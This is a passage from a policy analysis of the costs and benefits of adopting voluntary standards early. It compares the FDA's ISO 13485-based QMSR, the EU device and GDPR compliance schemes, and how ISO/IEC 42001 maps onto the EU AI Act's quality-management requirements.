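The FDA estimated the saving rather than measuring it. It started with its 1996 estimates of the hours of work each part of the old regulation required. It assumed that a site following both sets of requirements would need 10% fewer hours under the new rule, then multiplied the hours saved by 2022 wages and the number of sites. The 10% was based on FDA experts, who judged that the average cut would be between 5% and 25%. A 5% cut would save $270 million a year, and a 25% cut would save $1.35 billion.

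About 93% of the money comes from design controls, the requirements for planning, reviewing, testing and changing a device's design. Design verification, which means checking that a design meets its specification, accounts for 46%. The FDA estimated that this work takes 4,047 hours a year at a site with 250 or more employees, so a 10% cut saves about 405 hours.

That is hard to reconcile with the agency's explanation of the savings. It expected companies to spend less time preparing for inspections, auditing themselves, training staff and keeping duplicate files. A company that followed both sets of requirements would presumably have tested a design once and used the results for both. If the rule saved nothing on design controls, the total savings would fall from $577 million a year (before discounting) to about $39 million.

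Even $39 million is several times the estimated cost. Under the FDA's other assumptions, industry as a whole would break even if the rule cut effort by only 0.15%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the rule saves money overall, but the $540 million estimate is less certain because it comes from multiplying a guess by a very large number of hours.

It is also uncertain how many sites benefit. The FDA acknowledged that it lacked robust data on how many firms followed ISO 13485, so it used size as a proxy. It assumed that very small American sites did not follow the standard and that all other sites did, including all 15,025 foreign sites, which receive about 75% of the savings. But some larger American sites probably sold only at home and had never used the standard. If half of the larger American sites were in this position, spread evenly across the size groups, the yearly saving would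 fall by about $71 million, and those sites would also have to pay for the change.

### The cost of following both

The $409 covers only the later cost. A company that adopted ISO 13485 in, say, 2010 had already paid to train someone, buy or build a record system and rewrite its documents. If prices were the same, it spent as much on set-up as a company that waited until 2025. The early adopter then had to run two systems until the law changed.

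Judging by the FDA's estimate of the saving, running two systems had cost an American site with 10 to 19 employees more than $5,000 a year. Being ready for the new rule saved a site about $9,800, if the figures for very small sites are a fair guide. Following both systems for two years would have used up that $9,800, and some companies did so for much longer.

By the FDA's numbers, adopting ISO 13485 early was a poor investment as preparation for American law. The $540 million saving comes mostly from ending a cost that companies had been paying because they followed the standard while the law still differed from it. They may well have been right to pay it, since one foreign market could be worth far more than $5,000 a year, but that benefit comes from sales rather than lower compliance costs.

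The FDA considered keeping the old regulation as an option, and concluded that these companies would save just as much while firms not using ISO 13485 would avoid the cost of changing. It rejected the idea because two sets of rules could cause confusion and would defeat the purpose of harmonising. Its decision slightly favours exporters over very small American competitors, and the agency acknowledged that some of those competitors might leave the industry. But a one-time cost of $10,200 is a weak example of raising rivals' costs.

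### What a certificate is worth to the FDA

Several companies asked the FDA to confirm that complying with ISO 13485 would satisfy the new rule. The FDA said that it would not do so fully, because the agency had kept some requirements that the standard lacks or leaves vague:

- Manufacturers must inspect labels and packaging before use, since labelling errors cause many recalls. Automatic readers have missed some of these errors, so a person must also check at least a sample.
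- Records of complaints and repairs must contain the details that the FDA needs for reports of injuries and malfunctions.
- Records must include each device's or batch's unique identifier.
- American legal definitions replace ISO's where the two conflict.

Companies already selling in the United States had met similar requirements under the old regulation, so these additions required little new work. A foreign company entering the market with only an ISO 13485 system would have to do the work to meet these requirements.

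Following ISO 13485 helps a company satisfy the FDA more than holding a certificate does. The FDA will not accept a certificate in place of an inspection, because it does not supervise the auditors who issue most certificates and cannot be sure that they check its other requirements. It may accept an audit from the five-country programme instead of a routine inspection, but it relies on the audit report, not the certificate. At a public meeting in April, the FDA (2026) also said that a notified body's audit cannot replace the internal audits that the rule requires, although a company can use the findings to plan them.

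A company that had followed ISO 13485 without paying for certification was therefore about as well prepared for the American rule as a certified competitor. ISACA advises that some firms need only follow ISO/IEC 42001, without certification. The same advice would have been sound for device makers, at least those with no customer or foreign regulator asking for the certificate.

The change also gave FDA inspectors access to records that companies had expected to keep private. The old regulation kept inspectors from reading internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. The new one doesn't, because foreign regulators and auditors could already see them. Inspectors may also look at records from before February 2026. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Johnson & Johnson has trained its staff on this and is being "more careful"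 about the wording of its audits. Keisha Thomas, an FDA official, said that inspectors would need a reason to open such files. Still, a company that had criticised itself frankly for years now has more records that an inspector could use against it.

### The first inspections

Companies had two years to prepare for the rule, but the FDA didn't release its new inspection programme until 30 January 2026, three days before the rule took effect (Ropes & Gray, *A QMSR State of Mind*, 2026). The FDA later told companies not to rewrite old records merely to use ISO's vocabulary, but they still had to find and fix gaps in their practices.

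By early May the agency had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule. Eglovitch reports that risk management was the most common problem, followed by outsourcing, complaint handling and unique identifiers. *The QMSR is Here* (Mullen and Petrikovsky, 2026) reports that risk management accounted for more than 20% of all the problems inspectors cited. The old regulation mentioned risk analysis explicitly only in its section on design, while ISO 13485 requires attention to risk throughout, so a company that had followed the standard conscientiously should have had an advantage in risk management.

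The first published warning letter under the new rule went to Linemaster Switch Corporation, which makes foot pedals for medical equipment. According to the FDA's *Linemaster Switch Corporation* (2026), the inspection began on 4 February, two days after the rule took effect. Mullen and Petrikovsky describe five violations, including a risk procedure that didn't explain who did the work, when to update it or how to take account of complaints and recalls. In July the FDA sent a second letter, this one to Koven Technologies, partly because its risk files left out possible risks.

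These letters would be more informative if we knew each company's history with ISO 13485, though two cases would still prove little. If Linemaster had already been following the standard, its letter would suggest that the FDA reads the standard more strictly than private auditors do, or that the company followed it badly. If Linemaster was new to the standard, the letter would show a danger of waiting to adopt it.

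Some companies also had to deal with both regulations. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) counts five warning letters from April to June that alleged violations of the old regulation. When an inspection predates the change, the FDA cites the old regulation but expects the company to make corrections under the new one. A company that had started repairing its system to meet the old requirements might have to revise those repairs, which is a mild form of rework. A company that already used ISO 13485 would have less to revise.

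In October *QMSR*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported a senior industry executive's view that the sector was starting to accept the rule after initial nervousness. That is mildly encouraging, but neither an executive's impression nor a list of violations measures spending. Testing the FDA's 10% figure would require comparing the hours that the same companies spent on compliance before and after February 2026, and including companies that had never used the standard.

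### Being first with a product

The best-known evidence that going first is expensive in this industry concerns products. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examines about three decades of approvals for high-risk devices, such as heart implants. The FDA must approve most of these devices individually before a company can sell them, and it sorts them into narrow product categories. Stern compared the approval time of the pioneer, the first company to enter a category, with those of the companies that followed.

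Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer than followers in the approval process, which implies that followers waited about 21 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with their being least able to afford the delay. In earlier research on drugs, by contrast, early entrants were approved faster.

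Stern found that approval times fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines for evaluating a type of device, but had little to do with how technologically new the device was. Pioneers seem to have waited longer largely because neither they nor the FDA had a settled list of what applicants should prove, and less because the FDA needed time to understand unfamiliar technology.

This doesn't show that early adopters of standards face a similar penalty. A pioneer with a new device cannot sell it until the regulator has judged it, and no agreed test exists for doing so. A company that adopts a published standard already has a list of requirements and usually needs nobody's permission to start. The first companies to adopt ISO 13485, for example, did not have to wait for the FDA.

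Stern's result is more relevant when a new law begins to apply. The first companies that the FDA inspected in February 2026 had the text of the standard but had seen the inspection instructions for only a few days. Providers of high-risk AI could be in a similar position if they have to demonstrate compliance before authorities have decided how to use EN 18286, the AI Act's comparable quality standard. Early work on the standard would help them, but they would still not know what an assessor will accept.

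### Europe kept the standard and changed the law

The European Union shows what can happen to certified companies when the law becomes stricter but the standard stays in place. Under its 1990s device directives, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally needed a certificate from a notified body, and most used ISO 13485 for their quality systems. A breast implant scandal exposed the weakness of relying on these certificates.

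The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told assessors that it used medical-grade silicone in its implants, but it filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the visits. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

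After a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty under the directive to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, and had to act only when it had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. PIP's certificate had shown that the company could present an acceptable quality system on an agreed date, but not that its implants were safe. The case also makes the FDA's refusal to accept certificates easier to understand. The agency had inspected PIP's factory itself in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made its saline-filled implants.

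PIP's fraud added to the pressure for a stricter law, and in 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation. It requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. It also limited how long old certificates stayed valid, so a company that had held one for twenty years still needed a new one for the same device.

Manufacturers could keep most of their ISO 13485 systems, and in 2022 the European Commission cited the European edition as a harmonised standard under the new regulation. Much of the extra work was on the evidence for each device. Manufacturers had to review their clinical evidence and often collect more, partly because the regulation made it harder to rely on data from a competitor's similar device. They also had to rewrite technical files, plan how to monitor devices after sale and add unique identifiers. Much medical software moved into a higher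 risk class, so companies that had declared their own software compliant needed a notified body to assess it.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to do the product-by-product work required under the AI Act. The FDA's adoption of ISO 13485 was cheap for firms already using the standard because the agency didn't change its separate process for approving devices.

The EU then delayed its timetable repeatedly. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Notified bodies also needed fresh designations before they could issue the new certificates. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's proposal for an extension. In 2023 the EU moved the final deadline for many existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk ones and the end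 of 2028 for others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to update its quality system and apply for a new certificate by May 2024.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform that would replace the current five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews based on the device's risk. A manufacturer that had finished recertifying everything by the original deadline would have paid for some of the work as much as four and a half years before it had to, under rules that the Commission now wants to relax. It would also have avoided the worst of the queue. The extension's conditions favoured a middle course: updating the quality system and securing a place with a notified body, but leaving the most expensive evidence for each device until that body was ready to review it.

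## The GDPR: practices that regulators accepted and rejected

Device makers could prepare for the FDA's new rule with a standard that the agency had helped to write. Companies preparing for the GDPR had nothing so close to the law and relied on security standards, older privacy programmes and schemes that their own industries had designed. Regulators and courts later accepted some of these and rejected others.

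The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to apply it on 25 May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or the need to carry out a contract, for everything it does with personal data. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for a serious violation. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each country had written into its own law, so companies in different countries started with different amounts of work.

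### Evidence for a head start

The best-known voluntary standard in 2016 was ISO/IEC 27001, for managing information security. A certified company would usually have a list of the systems that held its data, rules about who could use them, checks on suppliers and a procedure for breaches. Much of this work carried over to the GDPR, which also requires appropriate security and prompt reports of breaches. But ISO/IEC 27001 does not cover whether a company has the right to hold data, including whether it needs a customer's consent. Its risk assessments, like those under ISO's other management standards, deal mainly with harm to the organisation. ISO and the IEC published a privacy extension, ISO/IEC 27701, only in August 2019, more than a year after the GDPR began to apply.

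No published study appears to have measured how much money such a head start saved. Researchers would have to compare GDPR costs between companies that had ISO/IEC 27001, an earlier privacy programme or a strict national law and similar companies that had none of these. The nearest comparison is *Does personal data protection matter for ISO 9001 certification and firm performance?* (2023), which covers 96 listed companies with and without certification to the quality standard but examines data protection and financial performance, not the cost of compliance.

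There are few studies of compliance costs of any kind, as Chander, Abraham and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Privacy*, a World Bank paper. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021), in *It may be a pain in the backside but*, found that technology vendors and professional services firms published many surveys before May 2018 and few afterwards. Surveys from that period more often recorded what companies expected to spend than what they had spent, and the publishers had services to sell.

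Germany already had some of the tougher data protection rules in Europe, which required many companies to appoint a data protection officer. Yet in *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026), a series of surveys by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, 0% of companies in 2016 and 2017 said they had fully or largely implemented the GDPR. The figure was 7% in early 2018 and 63% by the end of that year. These results don't rule out a large head start from the earlier law, because a company that had done a third of the work would have given the same answer as one that hadn't begun. But if so few companies finished early, researchers have few early adopters to study.

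Shortly before the California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020, Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) estimated the cost of the act's detailed regulations for the state's Attorney General in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. They expected companies that already complied with the GDPR to pay less. They cited a survey by TrustArc, a seller of privacy software, in which 83% of companies subject to the GDPR expected to reuse some of their compliance work.

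Roland-Holst and colleagues also modelled an alternative that would partly exempt companies complying with the GDPR. It lowered the estimated cost over ten years by about a quarter, from $11.1 billion to $8.4 billion in the middle scenario. However, this result follows almost directly from their assumption that 25% of the regulated companies could rely fully on their GDPR systems and would spend nothing more on technology and operations, which made up nearly all of the cost.

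California rejected the exemption. It agreed that companies could reuse much of their GDPR work, but the two laws define personal information differently, and the GDPR has no equivalent of California's right to opt out of the sale of one's data. The estimate also leaves out what these companies had already spent to comply with the GDPR, which most of them did because they had to.

### What the general cost studies can show

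Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, followed 276,638 companies outside the EU between 2011 and 2020. They measured exposure to Europe by the share of output that each country's industries sold to European consumers, then compared more exposed companies with less exposed ones. Among technology companies, greater exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits after the GDPR took effect but no change in sales, which suggests that compliance costs caused the fall. The effect faded after a year, and smaller companies bore most of it.

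This method cannot distinguish companies that prepared early from those that prepared late, because every company in the same industry and country gets the same exposure score. It may also miss early spending. Suppose a company normally makes a profit of €10 million a year and has to spend €200,000 on compliance. If it spends the money in 2018, its profit falls by 2% in the year the law takes effect. If it does so in 2017, the fall comes too early to count as an effect of the law, and 2018 looks like a recovery.

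*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the European companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to the American ones. Demirer and colleagues calculate that a 22% increase in the cost of data would cause the same reductions. Since data is a small part of most companies' spending, this increase would raise their production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

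These are running costs, so they leave out the one-off work that an early adopter hopes to have finished. But Demirer and colleagues estimated the increase for each company separately and found that it was smaller for larger companies. Other researchers could match such estimates to lists of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates to see whether certified companies also had smaller increases, though they would still have to deal with the selection problem.

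*Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), a report funded by Amazon, reviews this research and includes interviews with industry experts. The experts said that working out what the law required cost more than the technology did. One, from a young start-up, said the GDPR was the only law for which the company had needed a dedicated lawyer on call. The interviews help show what companies spend money on, but there are too few to show how much they spend. The report also cites Frey and Presidente as finding an 8% fall in profits, but their published estimate is 2.1%.

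Estimates of the average cost of complying with the GDPR vary so widely that they are of little use for judging savings. In 2012 the EU estimated that the GDPR would cost a company about €5,700 a year, according to Roland-Holst and colleagues. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys with estimates ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones.

The sources also disagree about whether the costs last. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from the French data protection authority, describes most of them as initial and one-off, which fits the fading effect on profits. In Bitkom's surveys, the share of companies reporting that their workload had grown since the GDPR took effect rose from 71% in 2020 to 84% in 2024. Bitkom wants lighter rules, and it asked companies for their impressions rather than figures from their accounts. But if the surveys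 are right, an early start helps less than it seems, because a company that writes its policies before a law applies still cannot prepare for later rulings and guidance.

### The advertising industry's consent framework

The clearest case of a rejected scheme is IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework. Websites sell much of their advertising space by automatic auction. While a page loads, the website offers the space to many advertising companies, which bid for the chance to show that particular visitor an advertisement. Those companies may need the visitor's permission to use personal data, but only the website is in a position to ask. The framework gave them a common way to pass on the answer:

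1. A consent management platform, a company that supplies websites with the necessary software, shows the visitor a banner with a set of choices.
2. The platform encodes the choices in a short line of characters called the TC String, and places a cookie on the visitor's device.
3. The platform shares the string with the advertising companies in the auction.
4. Each company reads the string to find out what the visitor has allowed.

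For example, a visitor to a news site might allow companies to count an advertisement's viewers but not to build a profile of her interests. The string should carry both choices to every bidder.

On 2 February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority decided, with the agreement of the other European authorities concerned, that the framework infringed the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan to correct the infringements. The decision rested on two findings that the industry disputed. The first was that the string was personal data, because companies could link it to a visitor's IP address. The second was that IAB Europe was a controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how personal data is used, although it had only written the rules and did not run the auctions.

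IAB Europe had not met its duties as a controller. It had no valid legal basis for processing visitors' choices and had not assessed the risks to visitors. The framework also did not clearly explain to visitors what would happen to their data. The law firm DLA Piper lists further violations involving security, privacy by design and the duty to appoint a data protection officer.

IAB Europe appealed to the Brussels Market Court, which put two questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the string could be personal data and that IAB Europe could be jointly responsible for it, but that this did not automatically make IAB Europe responsible for what advertising companies did with people's data afterwards. On 14 May 2025 the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision because of procedural faults, then used its own powers to confirm most of the violations and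 impose the same fine.

Both sides presented the judgment as a victory. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) emphasises that the court endorsed the authority's reasoning and its fine. IAB UK's *The Belgian Market Court annuls APD’s decision regarding TCF* (2025) emphasises the annulment and the court's finding that IAB Europe is jointly responsible only for the strings, not for the advertising that follows. The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the same judgment. The limit on IAB Europe's responsibility matters a good deal to the association, but for a website that adopted the framework in 2018, it matters more that the framework did not comply with the law.

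### What adopters had to redo

The judgment covers only versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework. By the time of the ruling, the industry was using version 2.2. DLA Piper thinks this version had already corrected many of the faults, but considers it an open question whether later versions comply. In January 2023, the Belgian authority had approved IAB Europe's plan for further changes. According to IAB UK, the plan was then on hold until the court ruled, so websites that had adopted the framework in 2018 could still expect more changes seven years later.

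Neither side's announcement includes a figure for what the changes cost websites and advertising companies. The consent platforms could make much of the technical change once and supply it to many websites. Each website still had to check its settings and wording, and may have lost advertising revenue if fewer visitors agreed to the new terms. The fine is a poor guide to these costs, because only IAB Europe had to pay it. To use invented figures, if 20,000 websites had each spent €500 on changes, the total would have been €10 million, or 40 times the fine.

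Waiting would not have spared a website this expense. From May 2018 it needed a valid legal basis to use visitors' data for advertising, so without the framework it had to design its own banner or stop using the data that way. Its own banner could easily have broken the same rules, and the website would then have paid for the whole redesign itself. The judgment did not make every website that used the framework liable, because national authorities decide that case by case.

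The framework's weakness was that a trade association had interpreted a new law for its own industry, and thousands of companies built the result into their systems before any authority had approved it.

### Approved schemes that the court struck down

Official approval reduces this risk but does not remove it. EU law allows companies to send personal data from Europe to the United States only if the data remains well protected. In 2000 the European Commission approved Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme in which American companies promised to follow privacy principles and certified their compliance each year to the US Department of Commerce. European companies could then send them data without further legal arrangements. The Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval in October 2015. The Commission approved a stricter replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016, and the court struck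 down that approval too in July 2020.

Both times, the court objected mainly to American surveillance. Companies could not stop US intelligence agencies from obtaining the data, and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge this in court. A company might have kept every promise it made under Safe Harbor and still lost the legal basis for its transfers in a day.

The company's notices, security measures and procedures for answering requests remained useful, because each new scheme required similar ones. But the company had to replace the legal basis, usually with standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission has approved for sending data abroad. The Commission issued new clauses in 2021, and companies had to replace the old ones by the end of 2022. The table shows what this meant for a company that used an official scheme whenever one existed and contract clauses when none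 did.

| Period | Legal basis for transfers to the United States |
|---|---|
| Until October 2015 | Safe Harbor |
| October 2015 to 2016 | Old contract clauses |
| 2016 to July 2020 | Privacy Shield |
| July 2020 to 2022 | Old contract clauses, with extra checks on the protection of the data |
| By the end of 2022 | New contract clauses |
| From July 2023 | EU-US Data Privacy Framework |

This company changed its legal basis five times in less than eight years, while one that used contract clauses throughout would have replaced them once. The official scheme was less durable than the clauses but cheaper to join, because a company using the clauses would have had to sign them with each partner and make the extra checks after 2020.

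In Bitkom's surveys, the share of German companies that considered the GDPR fully or largely implemented fell from 67% in 2019 to 57% in 2020. Bitkom thinks the 2020 ruling probably led many to judge their progress more critically. The pandemic and chance differences between the companies in each survey could also have contributed. But many companies had reason to reconsider. Even in 2025, 61% said they transferred personal data to the United States.

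From 2020 to 2023, Privacy Shield certification gave companies no right to receive data from the EU. When the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, companies that had kept up their certification could use the new scheme at once, provided that they updated their privacy policies within three months. Companies that had let their certification lapse had to apply again. Immediate access was a small benefit for three years of upkeep, unless customers also valued the certification as a sign of good practice.

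The new framework may not last either. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. His appeal does not suspend the framework, so companies can keep using it unless the court overturns it.

### The GDPR's own certificates and codes

The GDPR also has official voluntary schemes. Under Article 40, an industry association can write a code of conduct that explains how its members should apply the law, and submit it to a data protection authority for approval. Article 41 allows an accredited outside body to monitor the members. Under Article 42, a company can have a particular use of data, such as running a payroll service, certified for up to three years at a time, but the certificate does not reduce the company's responsibility to comply.

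An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not count as a GDPR certificate because it covers an organisation's management system, and the bodies that issue GDPR certificates must follow international rules for certifying products, processes and services.

A company that joins an official scheme may get credit when an authority sets a fine, but this reward is modest. Approved codes and certificates are one of eleven factors in Article 83, which does not specify how much weight they should have. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a €1 million fine over three years, and a certificate would reduce the fine by a fifth. The certificate would save the company an average of €4,000, which is unlikely to cover the cost of the audit. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company's failure to follow its code can even lead to a higher fine if that failure is directly relevant to the violation.

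Companies preparing for the GDPR in 2017 could not have used these schemes, because they were not ready. Authorities approved the first EU-wide codes in 2021 and the first EU-wide certification scheme, Europrivacy, in October 2022. The Belgian authority approved one of the codes, for cloud computing, about nine months before it ruled against the advertising framework. The cloud industry had sent an early draft to Europe's privacy authorities for comment by 2015, so approval took at least six years. IAB Europe had a working scheme before the GDPR applied, but its members did not find out what the authorities thought of it until afterwards.

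Few companies seem to want the certificates even now. All the experts Decarolis and Firullo interviewed said their organisations had never seriously considered one. They could not see what it would add, and they complained that authorities preferred investigating online advertising companies to helping them comply. Most of the experts worked for technology and advertising companies, so demand may be stronger in other industries.

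Certificates might be more useful to small suppliers, because companies can be liable for the suppliers that handle their data. Poland's regulator, for example, fined McDonald's €4.02 million for failing to supervise one properly. Under current law, a customer can treat a certificate as evidence that a supplier is reliable but still has to check for itself. Decarolis and Firullo propose a simpler certificate for small, low-risk suppliers, with a presumption of compliance that their customers could rely on.

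## How much of the EU AI Act does ISO/IEC 42001 cover?

A provider of high-risk AI that is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should already have most of the roles, training and document control that the EU AI Act calls for. It will have much less of the evidence that the Act requires about each AI system, and that evidence probably costs more to produce. Companies certified to the main international security standard were in a similar position under the GDPR. They could reuse much of their work, but the certificate earned them no legal credit.

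### Why Europe wrote its own quality standard

European standards bodies usually adopt an international standard if a suitable one exists. The European Commission states this preference in its guidance on the Act but excludes international standards that do not match the law. It counted ISO/IEC 42001 among those.

In May 2023, seven months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act. The two bodies' joint AI committee later declined to develop two of the key standards, one of them on risk, with ISO and the IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Some critics still thought the committee leaned too heavily on ISO, where small firms, academics and civil society have less of a voice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, raised this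 criticism with the Commission, which replied that it wanted standards covering every element of the Act's requirements (European Commission, 2025).

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for writing the European standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). These delays were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

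The two quality systems differ first in scope. A firm seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification decides which parts of its business the management system covers. If it certifies only the department that builds chatbots, the certificate does not cover its software for ranking job applicants. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, so the firm cannot leave out the hiring software.

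ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a firm choose its controls, whereas Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen elements that every provider's quality management system must include. Under the standard, a firm compares its own measures with the thirty-eight controls in the annex and records which it uses and why it left out the others. One certified firm may have detailed rules on where its training data came from, while another has excluded that control because it buys its models ready-made. The amount of work that carries over to the Act therefore differs between certified firms, and a buyer or regulator cannot tell from the certificate alone how much does.

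CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the European standard, defines quality as fulfilling the regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also considers what customers expect. Software that halves a pile of job applications might satisfy an employer but would still lack quality under the draft's definition if it breaks the Act.

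### What EN 18286 gives a provider

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for public comment in October 2025. To save time, they had agreed on an exceptional procedure for the AI standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the response to a draft was positive, they could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication.

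EN 18286 changed between the draft and the final text. For example, the draft's clause on building products ended at section 8.7, while a comparison that BSI staff presented in July 2026 refers to sections 8.8 and 8.9. A firm that had built its procedures around the draft would have had to recheck them.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. It reports that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The European Parliament's briefing confirms that a harmonised standard on quality management appeared that month. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore now claim a presumption of conformity, but only for the provisions that the standard covers. An annex to the October 2025 draft listed these:

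- Article 17(1), which contains the thirteen elements of the quality system. The presumption extends to the element on risk management only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9.
- The first sentence of Article 11(1), under which a provider must write the technical documentation before selling a system and then keep it up to date.
- Article 72, on monitoring systems after sale.

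The draft excluded Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt the quality system to the size of their organisation. A small firm that simplifies its procedures may therefore have to justify doing so on its own. CEN and CENELEC revised the annex before adoption, so providers need the published version for the exact limits.

The European Commission's request for the standards describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for AI systems. Article 17 sets requirements for providers, so a strict reader could doubt that any standard gives a presumption for it. The draft claimed one anyway, and the Commission has since cited the final text, so authorities seem unlikely to object.

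Most of the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 still have no harmonised standard. The October 2025 draft listed the main ones to come:

| Subject | Article of the Act | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
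| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

The standards were all still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and their contents are still changing. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, and the title of its first part in that version mentioned only "Logging", not transparency or human oversight. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

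The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, still gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. According to the European Parliament, the only harmonised standard published under the Act is a separate one on quality management.

### Article 17, element by element

The most detailed public comparison is *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, by three BSI employees, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026). They describe EN 18286 as having two layers. The first covers the organisation's management, planning, staff, documents and reviews, and they rate its overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high throughout. The second covers products, from design and testing to monitoring after sale, and they consider ISO 13485, the standard for medical device makers, a closer model for it. A device maker may therefore be better prepared for the product layer than a software company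 with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

BSI sells certification and training for both standards, so it can profit from the overlap and from the gaps. Its slides are also not always reliable on the law. The Act lets many providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, and it does not require a third-party assessment of deployers, the organisations that use a system. But a BSI slide advertising its testing service states that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need one.

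The table below combines BSI's comparison with the annexes of the October 2025 draft and the contents of ISO/IEC 42001. "Optional" marks a control that a certified firm may have left out.

| Article 17(1) | ISO/IEC 42001 supplies | To adapt | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for complying with the Act | General duty to consider legal requirements | Procedure for approving changes | Route to conformity assessment for each system |
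| (b) Design and design control | Optional controls on specifications and design records | Apply them to each high-risk system | Legal requirements turned into design requirements |
| (c) Development and quality control | Optional life-cycle processes | Criteria for release | Checks against the Act |
| (d) Testing and validation | Optional control on testing | Test plans and how often to test | Results for each system against the Act's requirements |
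| (e) Technical standards to apply | Nothing specific | None | A list for each system, and other means where standards fall short |
| (f) Data management | Optional controls on data quality, origin and preparation | Extend to every stage from collection to retention | Evidence for each system's data |
| (g) Risk management under Article 9 | Risk and impact assessments | Measure harm to people | Tests of the safeguards in each system |
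| (h) Monitoring after sale | Review of the organisation's performance; optional monitoring of systems | What the firm measures | A plan for collecting data from each system in use |
| (i) Reporting serious incidents | Optional plan for telling users about incidents | Internal alerts | Legal definition, deadlines and reports to authorities |
| (j) Communication with authorities and others | General communication rules | Who speaks for the firm | Procedures for authorities and notified bodies |
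| (k) Record-keeping | Document control | How long to keep records | Technical file for each system |
| (l) Resources and supply | Staff, skills and optional supplier controls | Supplier contracts | Measures to secure supplies |
| (m) Accountability | Roles and responsibilities | Assign every duty in Article 17 | Very little |

The draft AI Act standard's rules on recording failures and corrections match those in ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, and its guidance on how staff can report concerns is a modified version of ISO's. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft's requirements were meant to fit into a firm's existing management systems. A certified firm can therefore add to the system it has instead of running a second one.

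The regulatory strategy is the clearest gap. Naderi and colleagues find nothing equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft's own correspondence table leaves its entry blank. For each system, the provider must decide which legal requirements apply, how it will meet them, who will assess the result and which later changes would require a new assessment. If a firm retrains its hiring software every month as described in the original assessment, that is a planned change. If it then starts selling the same software to employers for deciding promotions, it has changed the intended purpose and probably needs a new assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 procedure for approving changes might send both cases to the same committee without requiring anyone to check whether the law calls for a new assessment.

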